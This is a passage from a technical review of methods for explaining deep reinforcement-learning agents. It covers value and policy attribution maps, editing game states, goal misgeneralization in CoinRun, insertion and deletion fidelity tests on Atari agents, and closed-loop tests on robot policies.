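The masks also change the agent they are meant to explain. In Seaquest, only the version with both masks learned to refill its oxygen, and it averaged 6,702 points compared with 2,728 for ordinary A3C. Its masks can't explain what the ordinary agent does. Gradients or perturbation are better for explaining an agent that already exists.

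### Changing a feature that only the value map marks

Editing the pixels is the easiest way to change a feature, but it can produce screens that the game would never show. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* recommends changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new screen. It also warns about "fat-hand" changes, which alter more than intended. For example, teleporting the agent to test the effect of its position also changes its distance from every enemy.

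After the change, one can measure the difference between the old and new action probabilities as

D = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π(a|s′)|,

where s′ is the changed state. D is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the policy switches completely to other actions. This calculation should also treat equivalent actions as one. If a new background swaps the probabilities of Ninja's two actions for moving right, which were 0.6 and 0.3, D is 0.3 before merging them and 0 afterwards.

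V should be measured at the same time, because the test assumes that the edit affects the critic.

| V | Action probabilities | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Change | Both outputs respond to the feature, perhaps for different reasons |
| Changes | Stay the same | The feature affects the forecast but not the action in these states |
| Stays the same | Change | The policy responds to something the critic ignores |
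| Stays the same | Stay the same | The value map was misleading, or the edit didn't remove the feature |

A similar edit to a feature that neither map marks is a useful control. If it changes the action probabilities just as much, the policy may only be reacting to an unfamiliar screen.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) covers the critic's half of this step. It studies a PPO agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft where the player gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements. It observes the game as a list of symbols, so one item is easy to change without changing the rest.

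They took an early and a late observation from each of 10,000 episodes and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, V was lower with the late inventory in both observations. This makes sense because V predicts future reward, and an agent that already has many tools has fewer first-time rewards left to collect. The agent made an iron pickaxe in about 97% of episodes, but an attribution map of V would give the tools negative scores, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent would avoid making them.

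Naderi and colleagues didn't report how the action probabilities changed. Running the actor on the same edited observations would have completed the test with almost no extra work.

The missing half matters for one of Naderi and colleagues' more striking findings. Of the 10,000 episodes, 69.0% ended when the agent walked into lava, which ends the game without the small penalties for losing health. Just before this, V was negative in 71.8% of cases, and food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%. They suggest that the agent recognised that its health was about to decline.

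That explanation is plausible. In a separate training run with a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent no longer ended its episodes this way, so the reward rules probably encouraged the behaviour. However, the trained agent doesn't use V to choose actions, and low supplies may just be common late in an episode. One could test this directly by refilling the supplies in these observations and measuring whether the probability of stepping into the lava falls.

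The second step can also show that a seemingly unimportant feature matters. The on-screen score in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, seems useful only to a critic, since it indicates progress. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes an A2C agent for which the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character. The researchers then held the score fixed, reset it, randomised it or made it count down from 3,000, without changing the game's real rewards.

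These changes reduced the reward the agent collected, usually because it died sooner. The saliency of the score hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274. A saliency map can therefore stay nearly the same while the agent's behaviour gets much worse. Still, a score that doesn't match the board never occurs in normal play, so some of the drop in reward may come from the unfamiliar combination.

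### Separating a feature from its usual companions

Changing one feature in a recorded state shows how the agent's next action changes, but not where the agent ends up. Finding that out requires running the agent in an environment where the possible explanations predict different behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a distinction between levels that helps in designing such an environment. Suppose the true goal is to reach some cheese and a proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually is. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

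Moving the cheese doesn't show which goal the agent pursues if the cheese lies on the only path to the corner, because an agent heading for the corner will reach the cheese anyway. Even in a level that does distinguish the two goals, an agent heading for the corner might reach the cheese by luck, so the test needs a control that measures how often this happens.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on both the actor and the critic. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level. In training, reaching the coin therefore always coincided with reaching the wall and moving as far right as possible.

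When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it hadn't just stopped working. This showed that the agent generally wasn't heading for the coin, but not whether it was heading for the end wall or just moving right.

Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. V was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradient maps of V highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin, and sometimes also highlighted enemies and buzzsaws. The maps show only the size of the gradients, because the signs were hard to interpret. Langosco and colleagues also point out that the maps alone couldn't rule out some effect of the coin on V.

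The result for the coin is an average, so the coin could still have small effects on individual screens. In the CoinRun agent that *Understanding RL Vision* describes, a false coin raised V by only 3 percentage points. That was a different network, but an effect of this size could easily be missed next to the large rise in V at the end of a level.

Someone with only this evidence about V would probably conclude that the agent was trying to reach the wall. They would predict that it would stop there, or turn back if it got past. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable.

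| Supposed goal | Coin moved away from the end | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
| Reach the wall | Runs on to the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Runs on to the wall | Continues through the wall |
| What the agent did | Usually ran on to the wall | Continued through the wall in all 114 cases |

In a typical episode, V peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and the agent kept going. There were no exceptions in 114 cases, so the true rate on similar levels is probably at least 97%. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to predict reward from the wall.

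They also say that an actor consistent with its critic should have stayed at the wall. That would be true of an agent that chose each move by comparing the values of the states it could reach next, but a PPO agent doesn't do that. In training, an agent next to the wall was about to receive a reward of 10, so a high V there was a correct forecast. Neither output was trained on the far side of the wall. It is a mistake to read the peak in V as the agent's destination, because it shows where the critic expected reward.

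The actor and critic in this agent share a convolutional network, as they do in Trumpp and colleagues' agents. Sharing a network therefore doesn't guarantee that their outputs will respond to the same features in a new environment.

"Move right" is also only the best of the descriptions the researchers tested. The policy might be heading for a feature further to the right, or it might have learned to press right in almost every situation. Testing the policy on more levels, such as ones where the route to the end first leads left, could distinguish these explanations.

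### Replications and larger behavioural tests

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the behaviour with another training algorithm, V-MPO, and averaged the results over 10 training runs. Their agents collected almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. This suggests the agents hit the coin only by accident on their way to the end. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

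*CoinRun* (2023) also reports the behaviour, after testing an agent on 50,000 new levels. Its score differs considerably from Langosco and colleagues' because the two studies use different baselines for accidental coin collection. The choice of baseline changes the estimate of how often the agent ignores the coin, but both studies find that it does.

Both replications concern the actor. Neither repeated the measurements of V or the permeable-wall test, so there is less evidence that the actor and critic had learned different things than that the agent ignored the coin.

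Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran behavioural tests on a much larger scale. They trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour in mazes. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one object followed by another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

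The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze agent. After training on yellow lines, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A preference found in one agent may therefore not hold in another.

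Agents trained on two objects in sequence often kept pursuing features of the first object after those features stopped earning reward. Brown and Young didn't examine the critics, but it would be useful to know whether V also still responds to those features. If a critic had adapted fully to the second object, its value map would not show them.

### What it means if the action doesn't change

If the background is bright in the map of V but changing it does not affect the action probabilities, this is evidence that the policy ignores the background in the states tested. It is weaker evidence about other states. In Seaquest, the oxygen gauge hardly matters to the next move when it is full, but it matters a great deal when it is nearly empty. A test using only frames with a full gauge would wrongly suggest that the policy ignores it. The test states should therefore include situations in which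 the feature could plausibly change the best action.

The number of states tested also matters. If none of 100 randomly chosen states shows an effect, up to about 3% of all such states could still show one. Small effects can also add up over an episode. A feature that shifts an action's probability by one percentage point at every step changes an average of three actions in 300 steps.

Some features matter only in combination. Naderi and colleagues tested this for V using 3,483 observations in which the Crafter agent was about to mine its first diamond. They edited the observations to remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, or both. In 95.6% of cases, V was highest when both were present. A diamond is of no immediate use without the pickaxe, so a test on states without a pickaxe could easily miss the diamond's effect. The same could happen when testing the policy, and changing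 features in pairs as well as singly solves this problem.

Changing features in pairs also helps when either one is enough for the decision, like the two items on the road sign.

An agent with memory may also respond late to a change in its input. Itaya and colleagues pasted a full oxygen gauge into the Seaquest screen while the submarine was rising for air. The policy mask immediately stopped highlighting the gauge, while the value mask took some frames longer to cover the whole gauge. They conclude that the policy mask reflects the current action and the value mask reflects developments over time.

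However, the submarine kept rising in the first two frames shown after the edit and dived only in the next two, when the value mask had also changed. The value mask can't have caused the dive, because it doesn't feed into the actor. The delay may occur because both branches receive features from a layer that carries information between frames. A test that measured only the first action after the edit would have shown no effect, even though the policy mask had already changed.

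A shared trunk also makes the result harder to interpret. A change to the background passes through the trunk to both outputs, so if the action probabilities stay the same, the policy's output is insensitive to that change on that screen. But training the trunk to predict V may still have affected what it learned. Garcin and colleagues point out that a trunk with limited capacity may leave out information the actor needs if it also has to store information for the critic.

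In that case, the background would harm the policy even though changing the background would never affect an action. Detecting this requires a comparison with separate networks, like the one Garcin and colleagues made. The choice of test therefore depends on whether the aim is to find out what the finished policy responds to or why training produced that policy.

Edits inside the network may also remove something else that the actor needs, so it helps to check which failures increase. In *Understanding RL Vision*, the edit for buzzsaws mainly increased failures caused by buzzsaws, which makes general damage to the network a much less likely explanation for the failures.

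### Information that is present but unused

A related mistake is to conclude that the policy uses a piece of information because the agent's activations contain it. A probe can predict the information from the activations even if later layers do not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the probe may also be detecting something merely correlated with its target.

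In an agent with a shared trunk, the value output is much like a probe trained to predict future reward from the trunk's features. A bright background in the map of V therefore shows that information about the background reaches the value output through the trunk. The policy output has its own weights and may not use that information.

Removing the information is a better test of whether the policy uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites 2021 work on "amnesic probing", which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes. In that work, how well a probe could decode information was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

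A probe's ability to read information from a model's activations doesn't reliably show whether the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, using patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

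Patching would work on an actor-critic agent too. One could run the agent on two screens that differ only in the background, copy some of the trunk's activations from the second run into the first, and record both V and the action probabilities. If only V changes, those activations carry information about the background to the critic without affecting the policy on that screen. If the action probabilities also change, patching in unrelated activations would show whether the policy is responding to the background or just to the disturbance caused by patching.

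## Checking that an attribution is faithful to the chosen output

An attribution can also be wrong about the output it is meant to explain. For example, a map of V may highlight pixels that hardly affect V, because the method approximates badly or its settings don't suit the game. Fidelity is how well the attribution scores match what changes the output.

A convincing map can have low fidelity, and people's sense of having understood an agent is a poor check. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for a different goal, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. People chose correctly 22.5% of the time with SARFA maps, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and 53.0%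 of the time with short videos of the agent in similar situations. Their accuracy didn't correlate with how well they thought they understood an explanation. The SARFA maps may still have been accurate, because they explain a single action and the question was about a long-term goal.

### The insertion test

*RISE* (2018) introduced two tests of fidelity for image classifiers, insertion and deletion. The insertion test has three steps:

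1. Replace every feature with its reference value, for example by making the whole screen black.
2. Restore the features in order, starting with the highest score, and run the network after each step.
3. Plot the output against the share of features restored, and measure the area under the curve.

In the insertion test, which reveals the highest-scoring features first, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large if the map ranks the features well. The deletion test starts with the full input and hides the highest-scoring features first, so a good map makes the output drop steeply and the area is small.

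Both tests have to measure the output that the map explains, because attributions of different outputs can rank the same features differently. In the example of the car with three actions, an attribution of Q(swerve) ranks the bonus first and assigns zero to the obstacle and the car behind. For a policy that picks each action a third of the time, an attribution of the advantage of swerving ranks the obstacle first, then the car behind, then the bonus. The table shows each output as the features appear, and the areas under the curves, computed with a horizontal axis from 0 to 1.

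| Order of restoring features | Q(swerve) | Area | Advantage of swerving | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus, obstacle, car behind (from the map of Q) | 1, 7, 7, 7 | 6.00 | 0, 0, 1.33, 2.33 | 0.83 |
| Obstacle, car behind, bonus (from the map of the advantage) | 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.00 | 0, 1.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 1.61 |

Both attributions are exact, and each scores better than the other when tested on the output it was computed for. Someone who tested both on Q(swerve) would wrongly conclude that the advantage map was inaccurate.

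A classifier's confidence usually starts near zero on a blank image and rises as the image appears. V, Q and A can start at any value and can fall as well as rise. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line that joins its two ends. By this measure, the map of Q for the car scores +2 on Q(swerve) and −0.33 on the advantage, and the map of the advantage scores −2 on Q(swerve) and +0.44 on the advantage.

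If the features don't interact, random orders average zero on this measure, so a positive score means the map did better than chance. If they do interact, the average can differ from zero. Hama and colleagues show that the area between the curves for an order and its reverse averages zero over random orders, whether or not the features interact.

The insertion test also can't detect a map that exaggerates the differences between features, because it uses only the order of the scores. Nor does a lower insertion score prove that an attribution is wrong, because correct Shapley values don't always give the order with the highest score. Suppose an output rises by 10 if the agent can read either of two items on a road sign, and by 4 if it sees a third feature. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. Restoring the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 10, 10 and 14, and an area of 9. Restoring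 the third feature before the second sign item gives 0, 10, 14 and 14, and an area of 10.3, because the second item adds nothing once the agent has the first.

### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues used the insertion test to compare five perturbation methods on DQN agents that play Pac-Man, Frostbite, Space Invaders and Breakout:

- Plain occlusion covers a small patch and records the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.
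- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method from Greydanus and colleagues, with the Q-values of all actions in place of logits.
- SARFA uses the softmax formula described earlier.
- RISE hides many random regions at once and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- LIME divides the screen into regions of similar pixels and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from which regions are visible. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the screen.

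They took 1,000 states from each game and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. They scored every map separately on the chosen action's advantage and on its Q-value, which stood in for the state value. Their advantage is the Q-value minus the unweighted average Q-value over all actions, as in a dueling network. They divided each Q-value by its value on the complete screen so that states with large Q-values wouldn't dominate the average.

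The table shows the average areas when the hidden pixels were black. The advantage and Q-value scores are in different units, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Output and game | Plain occlusion | Noise Sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME version | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | **1.70** | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | **1.22** | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
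| Advantage, Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | **0.59** | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Advantage, Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | **0.71** | 0.07 |
| Q-value, Pac-Man | **3.08** | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Q-value, Frostbite | **5.65** | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Q-value, Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | **1.11** | 0.56 |
| Q-value, Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | **7.48** | 2.13 |

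SARFA did best on the advantage in three of the four games but never on the Q-value. Plain occlusion did best on the Q-value in Pac-Man and Frostbite. The formulas predict this, since SARFA's softmax removes whatever raises all Q-values equally, while plain occlusion keeps it.

In Pac-Man, Huber and colleagues found that the other methods frequently highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps they inspected did. The score helps to predict future reward, but under the game's rules a player doesn't need it to choose a move. These maps alone don't prove that the agent's choices ignore the score. In Amidar, changing the displayed score made another agent die sooner.

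SARFA's lead in Pac-Man is large compared with the sampling error. The standard deviations across states were 0.8 for SARFA and 1.6 for plain occlusion, which would give standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.05 if the 1,000 states were independent. Successive game states resemble each other, so the true errors are larger. Each game also had only one agent, so another training run might give different results.

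The results also depend on the settings. The researchers tried 4,918 combinations on ten Pac-Man states and chose those that did best on the insertion test within a limit of three seconds per map. In this search, SARFA scored 7.03 on a combined scale with black circles of radius 1 and 1.46 with radius 2, but the smaller circles took 12 seconds, which was over the limit. The comparison therefore shows which methods work well within a time limit. If the code contains the same change to the relevance term as the preprint's appendix, the comparison may also not apply exactly to SARFA as Puri and colleagues define it.

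### Is the Q-value a good stand-in for the state value?

For a greedy DQN agent, the chosen action's Q-value equals V(s) when the whole screen is visible. But the test keeps measuring that action's Q-value when most of the screen is hidden, and another action may then have a higher one.

For the car with two actions, restoring the bonus raises Q(swerve) from 1 to 7 and the greedy state value from 2 to 8. Then restoring the obstacle leaves Q(swerve) at 7 but lowers the state value to 7. A test on Q(swerve) therefore wouldn't penalise a map for ignoring the obstacle.

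In Atari games the error may often be small, because the differences between actions can be tiny compared with the values themselves, as in Seaquest. But there is little reason to accept the error, since a DQN outputs every Q-value and taking the maximum takes almost no extra computation. Another option is the average of the Q-values, which equals any action's Q-value minus its advantage, as Huber and colleagues use the term.

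Dividing by the Q-value on the complete screen causes a different problem. In three of the games, random maps scored between 0.51 and 0.56, about what a straight line from 0 to 1 would give. A curve that jumped immediately to the final Q-value and stayed there would score 1. Plain occlusion scored 5.65 in Frostbite, so the Q-value on partly hidden screens averaged more than five times its value on the complete screen.

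Some overshoot is legitimate. With a good signed map, the first features restored raise the Q-value and the last ones lower it, so the curve should peak in the middle. But a half-black screen may also produce a high Q-value because the agent has never seen anything like it. The area under the curve doesn't show which of these caused the overshoot, so it helps to publish the curves as well.

### Rankings depend on how the test hides pixels

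When Huber and colleagues repeated the test with random noise in place of black pixels, the results changed completely. For the advantage, random maps scored slightly higher than all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins were only 0.02, so it is fair to conclude only that no method clearly beat chance.

The researchers suspected a mismatch between the test and the maps, so they made new plain occlusion maps with grey patches and new SARFA maps with blurring. The table shows one example of each.

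| Map | Replacement used to make the map | Test with black | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA, advantage in Pac-Man | Black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, advantage in Pac-Man | Blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map, advantage in Pac-Man | None | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Plain occlusion, Q-value in Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Plain occlusion, Q-value in Frostbite | Grey | 0.5 | 3.54 |
| Random map, Q-value in Frostbite | None | 0.51 | 0.88 |

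Changing the replacement reversed both results, so SARFA's lead on the advantage depends on which replacement is used. The black version of SARFA finds objects that change the agent's preference when they are replaced with black. This makes sense in Pac-Man, where the background is black and a black patch more or less deletes an object. On a bright background, the same patch would add an object.

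*Back to the Baseline* (2025) also argues, from theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods in insertion and deletion tests depends strongly on the reference input. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of perturbation for this reason, and subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

A reasonable minimum is to test a map with the replacement that produced it and with at least one other. If the map does well only with the first, claims based on it should be limited to that replacement. Scoring a random map too shows whether the map's score is better than chance.

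### Randomising the network

A saliency map should change when random weights replace the ones the network learned. To test this, Huber and colleagues randomized the agent's weights one layer at a time, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and made a new map after each layer. They compared the new maps with the original using three similarity measures. If a map stays nearly the same, it probably reflects the appearance of the screen more than what the network learned.

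Most of the methods passed, but randomizing the output layer changed the Noise Sensitivity maps little. This is a serious failure because that layer determines the final Q-values. Replacing the blur with black circles did almost nothing to fix this, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

They suggest that the original formula captures a general disturbance in the outputs because it includes every action. A short calculation supports this. Let Δh be the change that blurring causes in the features just before the output layer, and let W be that layer's weights. The Q-values then change by WΔh, and Noise Sensitivity adds up the squares of these changes. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are k actions, the expected sum is

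E‖WΔh‖² = kσ²‖Δh‖².

The expected map shows where blurring changes the features most, whatever the output layer has learned. The signed change in one action's Q-value has an expected value of 0 under random weights, so its pattern depends on that action's particular weights.

The measure that compares edges gave a misleading result for LIME, whose maps looked similar before and after randomisation. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME's fixed regions, whose borders appear in every map of the same screen. LIME did well on the other two measures.

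The check is easy to adapt to an actor-critic agent with two output layers. Randomising only the value output layer should change a map of V and leave a map of the policy unchanged. Randomising only the policy output layer should do the opposite. If a supposed policy map changes in the first case, the program is probably attributing the wrong output. However, passing the check doesn't show that the chosen output suits the question. A map of Q(swerve) would pass but would be the wrong map for explaining why the car swerves.

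### Testing the explanation that accompanies a map

Researchers can still draw a wrong explanation from a map with high fidelity. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and found 46 saliency-based claims about agents. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only 3 had further experimental evidence. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

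They recommend that a claim name the salient objects, what the agent has learned to recognise, and the behaviour that should follow. For example, saliency maps of Breakout often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent aims the ball through it. In the recommended form, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

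To test this, the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and kept its strength. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the wall left and strengthened when they shifted it right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but the test measured only saliency. The agent might still aim at some tunnels, and recording where it sends the ball would test this more directly.

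Another of their tests examined whether enemies in Amidar are more salient when they are near the player, as they seemed to be. In 1,000 frames of normal play, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation of −0.275 between its distance from the player and its saliency. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation for that enemy was only −0.028, and the correlations for all five were between −0.063 and 0.039. The impression that distance matters may come from watching a few striking moments, or from other things that change as an enemy approaches.

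They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring possible explanations but can't establish them.

### An Atari console with known answers

Fidelity would be easier to test if researchers knew the correct attribution. They usually don't know it for a trained network, but they can work it out for a computer program. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in two programming languages. Both versions exactly reproduce the reference emulator's memory and screen on all 64 games tested. They also provide gradients, which an ordinary emulator can't do because it works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions. The gradients come from smooth approximations, which leave the forward calculation exact.

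In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon. But the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and doesn't respond to tiny changes. A gradient map would therefore show the joystick as having no effect. With a smooth approximation for the position, the whole gradient was on the cannon. The reverse calculation gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches the controls.

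Maier and colleagues haven't yet compared attribution methods or studied a trained agent. They use gradients to explain the console, not a policy or critic that plays on it, so their work is a foundation for future tests. Until such tests exist, a handwritten value function like the car's is an easy way to check attribution code, because anyone can calculate the correct credits.

### Running the agent with inputs hidden

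An insertion test on recorded states measures how the output changes at one moment. It can't show whether an early mistake ruins the task or the agent recovers from it. In a closed-loop test, the agent keeps acting while some of its inputs are hidden, so its actions affect its later inputs.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) ran such tests on 30 simulated robot tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns four inputs into movements: images from a main camera, images from a wrist camera, the robot's own position readings and a written instruction. They divided each task into three to six phases and treated each input in each phase as one feature. They then calculated Shapley values for task success by rerunning the tasks with different sets of features replaced by average values.

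They then hid the one to five highest-ranked features and measured how much the success rate fell. In the insertion test, they kept only those features and measured how much the success rate recovered. Higher is better in both columns.

| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when one feature is hidden | 0.780 | 0.017 |
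| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Features that change the next movement a lot are thus a useful but imperfect guide to what the task requires. The third method may still measure changes in the action well, because the test scores it on a different output, task success. The insertion scores are low for every method, probably because a robot can rarely finish a task with only five of its 12 to 24 features.

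The robot could also succeed without its arm returning to the original path. Among pairs of features that seemed to substitute for each other, the later one restored success this way in 62.5% of cases, averaged over tasks. A test that measured only the path would have missed these successes.

The choice of replacement mattered less here than in the Atari benchmark. Rankings based on average values, grey images, blur and noise correlated with each other at 0.73 to 0.82. One likely reason is that hiding a whole camera removes its information with almost any replacement, while the effect of a small patch depends on its colour. The study covers only one policy and defines the phases from a single successful run of each task.

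*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared where robot policies direct their attention with what they need to succeed. OpenVLA's attention peaked on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for another policy, π0.5. Yet covering the target object lowered π0.5's success rate by 76 percentage points and OpenVLA's by 48. π0.5's drop was larger partly because it succeeded more often to begin with, but the attention figures don't predict how much each policy needs to see the object.

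Closed-loop tests can check an attribution of the policy or of task success, but they can't check an attribution of a critic that plays no part in choosing actions. Checking an attribution map of the state value V requires an insertion test on V.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to measure usefulness instead of fidelity. They would give a language model a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, then measure how well the agent performs after the model repairs it. The faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A control without any explanation method would show whether the explanations help beyond reading the code. The benchmark has no results yet.

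### What to report with an attribution

A reader can judge an attribution only with the following information:

- The output and its formula, including the action, any alternative action, and the policy that weights V or the advantage.
- The network that produces the output, whether it helps to choose actions, and any inputs that the policy doesn't receive.
- The reference input and the rule for removing features.
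- The value of the output on the real input and on the reference input, with its units.
- Whether the scores keep their signs, and how the map scales them.
- The number of states, and how the researchers chose them.
- A fidelity score on the same output, next to the score of a random map, for at least two kinds of replacement.
- For any claim about behaviour, an experiment that could have shown the claim to be false, and its result.
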